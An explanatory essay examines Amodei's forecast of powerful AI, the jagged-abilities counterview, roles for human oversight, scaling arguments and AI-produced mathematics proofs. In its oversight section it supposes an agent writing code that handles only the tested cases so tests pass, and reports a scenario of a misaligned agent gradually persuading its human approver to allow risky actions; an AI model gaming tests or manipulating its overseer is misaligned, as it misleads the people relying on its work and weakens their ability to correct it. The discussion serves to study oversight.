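# The "country of geniuses in a data center" forecast, uneven AI abilities and the need for human oversight

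## What the forecast says and what the rival view says

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that perhaps as early as 2026, AI would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." A rival view is that AI will be superb at some work and oddly weak at other work, so people will still have to assign it tasks, combine the results and check them. Both views expect very capable AI, but they differ over how much of the work will still involve people.

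Both views concern general-purpose AI models, which are programs that can handle many kinds of task. The most capable current ones are called frontier models. Developers build a model by running text, images and other data through a very large network of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers to reduce errors in its output. They then train it further to improve particular skills. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant for mathematics and code, where a program can do the scoring. These are called verifiable tasks because their results can be checked reliably and easily.

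An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a file store and the means to run code, that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering. Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Examples in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) include OSWorld, with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs, and TheAgentCompany, with 175 tasks of the kind an employee of a software firm might get. High scores should be read with some caution. Bengio and colleagues point out that models have sometimes trained on the test questions, and that systems often do worse in real use than in controlled settings.

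### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

Amodei finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and overhyped, and uses "powerful AI" instead. He listed six properties of powerful AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated them almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

The most quoted property of powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, is that it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. By "smarter" he means general problem-solving ability, enough to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

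The condition about interfaces gets less attention and may be harder to meet. The system has every interface available to a remote worker, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can use them to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all of this better than the most capable humans. Taken literally, this means it must outperform them at filing expenses on a badly designed website as well as at proving theorems.

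It also works alone on assigned tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based that range on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as human colleagues do, and some could be specially trained for particular jobs.

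Amodei's definition still allows for human contact, since his employee-like system asks "for clarification as necessary". Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House used looser wording, in which the system seeks "clarification and feedback when needed". Feedback implies that somebody looks at the unfinished work. That version also requires only "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners and leaves out the millions of copies and their speed, so a system could meet it and still fall short of Amodei's definition.

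Amodei gives no figure for how many questions count as necessary. An employee who asks once a week what the client wants is working independently, but one whose manager has to find their mistakes every afternoon is not. Running many copies makes the condition stricter than it looks. If a million copies ran at ten times human speed, and each asked one question per week's worth of human work, people would face ten million questions a week. Either the questions would have to become very rare, or other AI systems would have to answer most of them.

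Amodei also imagines people taking direction from AI. His "virtual biologist" would run laboratory robots or tell humans which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. He expects the outside world to slow even this system, because cells grow at their own pace, data are sometimes missing and clinical trials take years. A drug delayed by trials is therefore no evidence against the forecast, but an AI system's inability to design the trial without an expert correcting it would be.

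### Jagged ability and the rival view

The rival view starts from the observation that current AI systems have jagged abilities (some writers say "spiky"). They perform very strongly on some tasks and weakly on others that look similar or easier to people. According to *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, one skill often predicts related skills in humans but not in AI. The management scholar Ethan Mollick and several co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, in an experiment with consultants.

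A group at Google DeepMind has turned the idea into a number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score x on each task with the human average μ, and divide by the spread of human scores σ (their standard deviation):

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap each z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across N tasks:

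J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Their worked example uses two tasks: AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average on AIME 2025 and 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, which gives J = 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above on AIME 2025 and 0.47 above on ARC-AGI-1, and J fell to 0.91.

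Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that uneven abilities alone do not create a need for human work. Gemini 3 Pro is still uneven on this measure, yet it beats the human average on both tasks. A model could also score zero for unevenness by being equally bad at everything. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick reports a similar objection from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that if AI keeps improving while human ability stays the same, even AI's relative weak spots will end up above any human. The rival view holds only if AI's weakest abilities fall below what a job requires, in parts of the job that nobody can skip.

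Mollick answers that a system works only as well as its worst component. He cites a team that used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, the painstaking surveys of medical evidence that doctors rely on. The work took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of errors, but they meant that an expert was still needed. Neither looks like a deep limit on machine intelligence, and Mollick himself expects AI companies to work on such bottlenecks one at a time, with a sudden advance whenever one is removed.

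In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives several reasons why new bottlenecks might keep appearing. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and business strategy and event planning do not provide one that is quick and trustworthy. Much of the context of a job is also never written down. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university portals, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know which person to call when something fails. Some settings contain adversaries who try to make the AI go wrong. Plenty of seemingly mental work also depends on physical experience, such as years of tinkering in a laboratory. Toner accepts that AI may surpass people at most or all things in the long run, and does not conclude that progress will be slow or dull. The claim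 concerns the order in which abilities arrive and how long pairings of human and machine stay useful in the meantime.

The models' weak spots have moved. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks as weaknesses. By November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was calling Anthropic's newest public model almost an AGI, at least for intellectual work on a computer, and wrote that its jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (confident false statements). The remaining weaknesses were harder to describe. He asked the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, and judged the resulting plan plausible. He guessed that he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week, which is very little for a business but dozens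 of times the limit he had set. He did not go on to try it, so his estimate is untested.

In testable form, the rival view is that AI reaches the level of top experts in some fields while whole jobs still come out worse unless people coordinate the work and check it. Firms may keep people on out of habit or because the law requires it, so their presence proves little, and the claim has to be judged by the results when they step back. Feng and colleagues propose a suitable test, in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the required standard, the testers let a person approve or reject its steps, then give advice, then share the work, until it passes. They measure the least help the agent needs to pass. If that amount fell to an occasional clarification across most fields, the rival view would be wrong and AI would meet Amodei's definition, at least on independence.

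The two views can also both be right at different dates. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its remaining deficits. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for another year or two, which is consistent with the systems of that month having gaps.

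### Four human roles

"Keeping people involved" can mean at least four things. People choose goals by deciding what is worth doing and what would count as success. They supply context and join up work by splitting a project into parts, passing on what the instructions leave out and fitting the pieces together. They check results. They also authorise or refuse actions that spend money, delete data or affect other people. The first two roles make up coordination, which differs from checking a single result.

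Suppose a shop asks an agent for a program that deletes the records of every customer who has bought nothing for two years. The agent writes it, the tests pass, and a formal proof confirms that the program does exactly what the request described. But the manager only wanted to stop posting catalogues to those customers, and the accounts department needs their old invoices for the tax office. AI has removed the need for a person to check the code against the request, but the goal was still badly chosen and the agent still lacked context. The shop may also want a named person to approve any permanent deletion, however good the code. Conversely, an agent that had read the firm's emails might work out the real purpose but write a program full of bugs.

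Something similar happened when Mollick asked Anthropic's model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, as something fun and engaging. The first version was accurate but so dull that he sent it back. The next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but Mollick had to notice every one himself, and fact-checking would not have caught them. He was unsure whether the model's taste or his own instructions were to blame.

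Feng and colleagues classify AI agents by how involved the user is. The user can be an operator, who does most of the planning, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer, who only watches and can switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose the user's role. A very able agent can ask for approval before every step, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task, so the amount of human involvement in a product is a poor guide to what the AI could do without it.

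"Human in the loop" means that a person must direct, check or approve the work before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare that person to a gate, because nothing comes out without them. Someone "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can stop or change it. A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, like a clerk who clicks "approve" all day without reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what the clerk would need: authority to intervene, relevant skill, willingness to use it, a correct picture of the situation, and an intervention that is feasible at the time.

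### Two reasons for oversight

People may need to watch an AI system because it cannot do the work well enough, or because they cannot be sure it will behave as they want. In the shop, an agent that misreads a date format and writes a program that deletes the wrong customers lacks ability. An agent that sees that the tests cover only ten customers, and writes code that handles only those ten, raises doubts about its conduct. Both programs are wrong, but a more skilful agent would be less likely to misread the date and might be better at writing faulty code that passes the tests. Bengio and colleagues also treat the two problems separately, with one chapter on reliability and another on loss of control.

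Amodei defines powerful AI entirely by its abilities. In the 2024 essay he remarks that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit those of the people it serves, would not want to break laws or harm anyone, and he leaves unaligned AI to the separate discussion of risks. A system could therefore have all six properties and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. In September 2026, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, he argued that slowing down could give an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and that using the time to advance alignment would greatly reduce the danger. He was worried about systems becoming too capable, so greater ability alone would not have reassured him.

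Doubts about an AI system's conduct can become more pressing as its abilities improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities is arguably less likely to escape human control, because it depends on people to fill its gaps and cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields alone. They add that such a system may still cause accidents if it has superhuman skill in one area but little common sense. As the gaps fill in, people have fewer mistakes to catch and less reason to stay attentive. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit this inattention and gradually persuade the person approving its actions to allow risky ones.

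## Amodei's forecast and the argument for it

Amodei and Anthropic have stated the forecast several times since 2024, with different dates and very different degrees of confidence. The most confident version has only a few months left to come true, and the most cautious allows for almost any date.

### How the wording changed

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He acknowledged that many people doubted it would come soon and some doubted it would come at all. The essay was about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the date mattered little to it.

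Five months later, Anthropic presented this possibility as an expectation in some of its documents. In its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) still wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the public announcement of the submission, however, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to Amodei's essay, where he had only raised the possibility. Anthropic also stated without qualification in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which runs until January 2029.

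The forecast grew firmer again in Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, where Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the next year. He combined the earliest date in the essay with the word "expect" from the announcement. He was also now forecasting when consumers would have the technology, which is usually some time after the laboratory does. Lobbying may explain part of the change, since a company asking a government to find 50 gigawatts of extra electricity by 2027 has little reason to emphasize the chance that the technology will be late.

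In January 2026, Amodei went back to hedging his forecast. He said powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" that it would come in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come within the next few.

A month later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel got him to give probabilities for his forecast. Amodei gave about 90% for a country of geniuses within ten years. His hunch that it would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing". He also remembered his 2024 essay as firmer than it was, telling Patel he had said that powerful AI would come in 2026, maybe 2027, though he added that he might be off by a year or two.

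In June 2026 Amodei said that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, held for another year or two.

| Date and speaker | Strength of the claim | When powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | "could" | 2026 at the earliest, possibly much later |
| March 2025, Anthropic | "we expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026, Amodei | "decent chance" | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
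| February 2026, Amodei to Patel | About 50/50 | Early 2027 to early 2028, perhaps early 2029 |
| June 2026, Amodei | "likely", if scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Over the 20 months from October 2024 to June 2026, the near end of the window moved later by about 18 months. Amodei also made a stronger claim, going from calling 2026 possible to calling 2027 or 2028 likely. Without that change, this would look like a forecast that always lies a year or so ahead. Anthropic's version from March 2025 is the one at serious risk of being wrong, because its window closes in early 2027.

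By autumn 2026, Amodei was arguing about how fast powerful AI should arrive as well as when it would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and he wanted the industry to slow down before models reached critical levels of capability. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called that growth a warning sign. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". He also proposed speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors, which assumes that this has not happened yet.

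Amodei's campaign makes his forecast harder to judge. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, it may be late because the forecast was wrong or because the campaign succeeded.

### What the odds commit him to

Amodei divided the 10% chance that his forecast would not come true within ten years into two halves. About 5% covers upheavals outside the technology, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. The other 5% covers the possibility that the technology itself might never fully master tasks whose results are hard to verify. Later in the same conversation, he put the ten-year figure at 95% or even 99%. These numbers are safer to read as a statement of near-certainty than as calculated probabilities.

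Amodei's hunch about the next few years is a much weaker claim. If he gives 50% to arrival by early 2029 and 90% to arrival by early 2036, he gives 40% to the seven years in between. Non-arrival by early 2029 would therefore be only modest evidence against him. If a hypothetical sceptic gave 10% to arrival by that date, arrival would favour Amodei by five to one (50% to 10%), while non-arrival would favour the sceptic by less than two to one (90% to 50%).

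Patel suggested that people sometimes excuse AI's limited economic effect by claiming that the abilities are already there and only adoption is slow. Amodei agreed that adoption takes time but did not accept that AGI had basically arrived. He said everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed, and added, "We don't have that now." This test is cruder than his six properties, but nobody who accepts it can claim in 2027 that the country arrived without anyone noticing.

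### The scaling argument

Amodei traces his confidence to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis is that clever new methods matter much less than researchers like to think. A few plain ingredients do most of the work:

- the amount of computing power
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale

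He also listed techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable. The computer scientist Rich Sutton published a similar argument, "The Bitter Lesson", a couple of years later.

The best-documented support comes from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As computing power C rises, the prediction error L falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

L₀ is the error from the part of the text that no model could predict, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the removable part of the error by the same factor, 10^(−α). The curve has been useful because developers can fit it on small models and then predict how a much larger one will do.

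Amodei then argues that reinforcement learning behaves the same way. Patel had objected that nobody had published a scaling law for it. Amodei replied that other companies had published results for mathematics contests in which the score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training time T:

score = a + b · log₁₀ T

If ten times as much training lifted a model's score from 40% to 60%, for example, another tenfold increase would lift it to about 80%. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the amount of training again. The gains would shrink as scores neared the top. Amodei added that Anthropic saw the pattern across a wide variety of tasks, not only contests. The contest results are public, but Patel's listeners had only Amodei's statement as evidence for the other tasks.

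The next step is generalisation, which means doing well on tasks a model was not trained on. Amodei illustrated it with two early language models from OpenAI, where he then worked. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, about a billion words by his recollection, and getting better at that kind of text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it started to pick up skills that nobody had set out to teach it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect a crude linear regression.

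He expects reinforcement learning to repeat this history. Developers began with contest mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. Patel asked why companies would build practice environments for particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack, if models were about to learn like people. Amodei answered that the environments are there to make the training broad, just as nobody trained GPT-2 on web pages to teach it each page. The analogy is reasonable and has one precedent, but pre-training could draw on the whole internet, whereas someone has to build each practice environment and decide what counts as success in it.

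None of these curves shows which point corresponds to a Nobel Prize winner's ability, or when models will reach it. Amodei estimates a date from them by a rougher kind of extrapolation. He described models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work, with code further ahead. In January he pointed out that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. He concluded that if the trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but he conceded that the trend was not certain to continue.

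Amodei wrote that more computing power and more training tasks make AI predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure". This doesn't cover skills that nobody can measure well, such as judging which research question is worth five years of work, and these could lag behind without changing the measured trend. Lockwood, in notes on the January essay, criticizes Amodei's broad reading of scaling laws, which he sees as jagged up close and smooth only from a distance. He compares that reading to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, so that it would still hold.

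Amodei adds a feedback loop to the trend. AI writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next model, which can then do more of the work on the one after. In January he thought AI might be building its successors autonomously within one to two years. The effect was still small in February, when he guessed that coding models made AI development as a whole 15–20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months before. Patel was sceptical of such impressions and cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the commercial pressure on Anthropic was too great for it to fool itself about productivity.

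He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that shows how far speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 30% of the effort and AI makes it twice as fast, the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, which falls within Amodei's range. Even if coding took no time, S would be only 1.43. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the other 70%, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

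By September, Amodei had concluded that AI's growing ability to build AI was the main cause of the acceleration since the summer. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) provided some outside support for the acceleration itself, reporting a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company can also speed up by buying more chips and hiring more people, so the doubling does not show how much AI's ability to build AI contributed.

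### Tasks that nobody can score

Amodei told Patel that his one bit of fundamental doubt was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

Mars mission plans, scientific discoveries and novels are hard to score for different reasons. Nobody can fly enough missions to Mars to compare the plans. Scientists may need years to find out whether a discovery matters, and readers keep disagreeing about how good a novel is. Reinforcement learning can also use human ratings, and Amodei counted these "more subjective" rewards among the training goals that fit his hypothesis. But people rate slowly, and they can prefer an answer that only sounds good.

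Patel thought the doubt implied that Amodei did not believe AI models really generalised, since people get good both at tasks with clear feedback and at tasks without it. Amodei answered that he was almost sure the models' abilities would carry over to tasks without clear feedback, because developers already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others. He did not support this with a measurement. The nearest he came to an example was that models were already fairly good at writing the comments that explain code, which came up when Patel objected that software engineering includes work that no test can check.

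Some generalisation has clearly happened, because models trained heavily on mathematics and code are also useful for other tasks. The reply also relies on a hope, not yet confirmed, that generalisation will go far enough to produce a Mars plan or a novel as good as the best human work. In the failure Amodei described, AI would master the verifiable tasks and many of those skills would carry over, but developers would never "fully color in the other side of the box".

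That outcome is very close to the rival view, and it would not meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes writing extremely good novels. By his estimates, it has only about a 5% chance of describing the world in ten years. It could be much more likely to describe the next three years, since his hunch is that there is a 50% chance powerful AI arrives later than that.

Mollick's tests in November 2026 offer a little evidence about tasks whose results can't be verified. When he asked Anthropic's newest public model to turn Auden's literature course into something fun, it got the facts right and fixed each fault within minutes, but it did not notice by itself that its first version was dull. Its ability to write had carried over better than its ability to judge the result, although this was one user with one project, and Mollick wondered whether his own instructions were at fault.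 His business plan is also limited evidence. He found it plausible but never tried to run the business, and a model can learn from human ratings to produce plausible plans without learning what works.

Amodei had almost no doubt that AI would succeed at tasks whose results can be checked, such as proofs and code, so success at them cannot settle this dispute. He was confident that AI would handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years, barring an outside upheaval. Evidence against him would have to come from work without checkable answers. If models kept getting better at proofs and code for several years while experts saw no improvement in the models' research plans, that would seriously undermine his account of generalisation.

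Amodei answers the jaggedness argument more directly in a footnote to his January essay. He granted that AI has a different profile of strengths and weaknesses from people, but wrote that it was advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the unevenness might not matter in the end. This depends heavily on how uniform the progress is. Suppose an AI's mathematics has just reached the level of a top expert, its strategic judgement is 20 points below that level on an imaginary scale, and both improve by 10 points a year. Its judgement reaches the expert's level in two years, and human strategists are needed only until then. If judgement improves by only 2 points a year because nobody can score it, reaching that level takes ten years.

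Amodei's smooth curves are consistent with either case if most of the tests behind them have clear answers. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need experts to assess unscored work every year by the same standard, and would need to compare the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance.

### Learning on the job

Patel's other objection was that AI models do not improve with experience as employees do. He gave the example of his own video editors, who learn over several months what the audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs he prefers. He asked when an AI would have the skill that an editor has after six months in the job.

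This is the problem of continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience at work. A model can already learn within a single task. If its context window, the text and other material it can take into account at once, contains ten examples of good edits, the model can imitate them. This does not change the model itself, so it starts the next task from the same point unless a person or a program saves the lessons and supplies them again.

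Amodei first answered that a good enough AI could catch up by research. It would watch the old interviews, read social media posts about them, go through the history of edits, and question Patel and his staff. He saw reliable computer use as the obstacle. Citing figures from memory, he said that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop and web tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in roughly a year and a quarter.

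Patel did not think poor computer use was the obstacle. He had tried to build AI tools for text-only jobs that need no mouse or browser, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he had no way to coach them towards a nine over the following months, and he still hired people.

Amodei then pointed to programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and he rarely heard them complain that the model lacked a year's experience at the company. The model could read the existing code and learn in minutes what would take a new employee months. This is evidence that some of what people call experience is information a model can read.

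Programming is also a favorable case, as Patel replied, because a codebase is a detailed written record of what a team has decided, and few other jobs have one. Amodei answered that if reading the code is enough, the context window can replace learning on the job wherever the information is available. The dispute is over whether it is available. A video editor's knowledge may consist of a hundred small reactions from Patel that nobody wrote down, and Toner's colleague with the grant portals has the same kind of knowledge. An AI could ask about it, but it would need to know what to ask, and the people involved would need to be able to explain their own taste.

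Amodei also suggested that a context window of a million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, could amount to days of human learning. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is closer to 1,000 hours. Patel noted that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much less since, and that users reported models performing worse when the context was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. Developers have to train models on long contexts and find enough computer memory to run them. He admitted he no longer followed the details.

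He also doubted that continual learning was necessary. He said broad training plus learning in context "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, though he was not sure and allowed that there might be gaps. If continual learning proved necessary, he saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve it within a year or two. Both views are expectations, and the programming evidence supports the weaker claim that models can be very valuable without continual learning, which Patel did not really dispute.

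The six properties of powerful AI do not include learning on the job. A system could work alone for weeks, better than any expert, and still start every assignment knowing as little about the job as a new recruit. Whether that would satisfy an employer depends on how much of the job is written down. If little is, people would have to keep supplying context, even if the system made no errors for them to catch.

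Amodei accepted that there is a real and deeper puzzle behind this dispute, which is that models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Patel, loosely paraphrasing Sutton, objected that a system with the core of human learning would not need so much data or so many purpose-built practice environments. Amodei suggested that training a model is partly like evolution, which equipped the human brain before birth, and only partly like a person's education. If so, a model may need enormous training once and then learn quickly in each new job. He guessed that the puzzle would probably not matter in practice.

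A fair test would give an AI the video editor's job for six months, with the same notes and feedback as a human recruit, and compare each one's last month with its first. Pressed for a date, Amodei gave even odds that in one to three years Patel would have no preference between the AI and the human, the same forecast he gave for the country of geniuses.

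## Mathematics: results beyond what experts had achieved

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and by late 2026 AI had done so many times. In the autumn alone, models settled questions in algebra, geometry, number theory and computer science that specialists had worked on for decades. These proofs are the best evidence from any field of genius-level ability in AI. Because a computer can do most of the checking in mathematics, the work people still did is worth examining.

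### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, because each of the n² entries in the answer combines n pairs of numbers. For centuries people thought no method could use fewer. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had set out to prove that this was impossible.

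Saving one multiplication in eight matters because Strassen's method can be applied repeatedly. Each large matrix is split into four blocks, and the blocks are multiplied using seven smaller matrix products, each of which can be computed the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and the total grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be less than 2, since every method must produce n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

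By 2026 the best known upper limit on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, was 2.371177, less than 0.0002 below the previous record. OpenAI then reported a limit below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The work came from an internal model that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026).

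OpenAI's October proof established the limit without spelling out an algorithm that reaches it. By the end of the month Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had written one down, starting from a construction in OpenAI's paper. It concerns polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Suppose one polynomial A has to multiply a long list of others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎. Pass first combines neighbours on the list into c differences and multiplies each difference by A. When he shifts the results and adds them up, everything in the middle cancels:

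(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … + (zᶜ⁻¹AP₍c₎ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎) = AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎

If the list is long enough, AP₁ occupies the low powers of z and the last product occupies the high ones, so Pass can read off AP₁ and work out the other products from it. He gets c + 1 products for c multiplications. This is not yet a saving, because each difference is slightly longer than the polynomials that went into it. But the cancellation has left an empty stretch between the two surviving products, and the useful part of one more product fits inside it. That makes c + 2 outputs for c multiplications, with no further lengthening. Pass repeats the step in many variables and converts the result into a recipe like Strassen's, which can reach any exponent above

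(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already better than the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. This kind of result is usually harder because it has to rule out every possible algorithm. Earlier researchers had shown only that the number of multiplications must exceed n² by a constant factor such as 2.5, which still allowed an exponent of 2. OpenAI's proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4, then uses that algorithm to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it falls below a separately proved minimum. This contradiction means ω is exactly 9/4, not 2 as expected.

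None of this will speed up computers soon. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that the constant factors hidden in the formula are so large that the method would be faster only for impractically large matrices.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

In this part of mathematics, an operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay still and points in the plane of its equator stay in that plane, so both the axis and the plane are invariant.

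The invariant subspace problem is to determine whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, and a bounded operator is one that cannot stretch lengths by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is closed if it contains every limit that its points approach.

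In the 1980s the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo posted a 13-page paper arguing that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space does have such a subspace, and Brownlowe (2023) explained to general readers what was at stake in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* Another mathematician, Charles Neville, posted an argument for the same conclusion that year.

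Anthropic settled the question with the opposite answer on 2 December 2026. An internal research version of Claude, its AI model, constructed an operator on a Hilbert space with no such subspace, using small shifting blocks linked together. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The theorem contradicts the two 2023 papers and has a computer-checked proof.

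### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple method for finding it is to sort the links from cheapest to most expensive, then accept each one in turn unless it would close a loop. But sorting a long list takes longer than reading it, so computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the tree in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices.

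*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work going back to a method that the Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published in 1926. Later researchers reached linear time by using random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle, without using random choices, missed linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) closed the remaining gap on 23 November. Like the work on matrices, this result is of theoretical interest.

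Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said that they had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which AI models also helped to write, cited the paper in work on a related problem, finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others.

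| | Matrix exponent | Invariant subspaces | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
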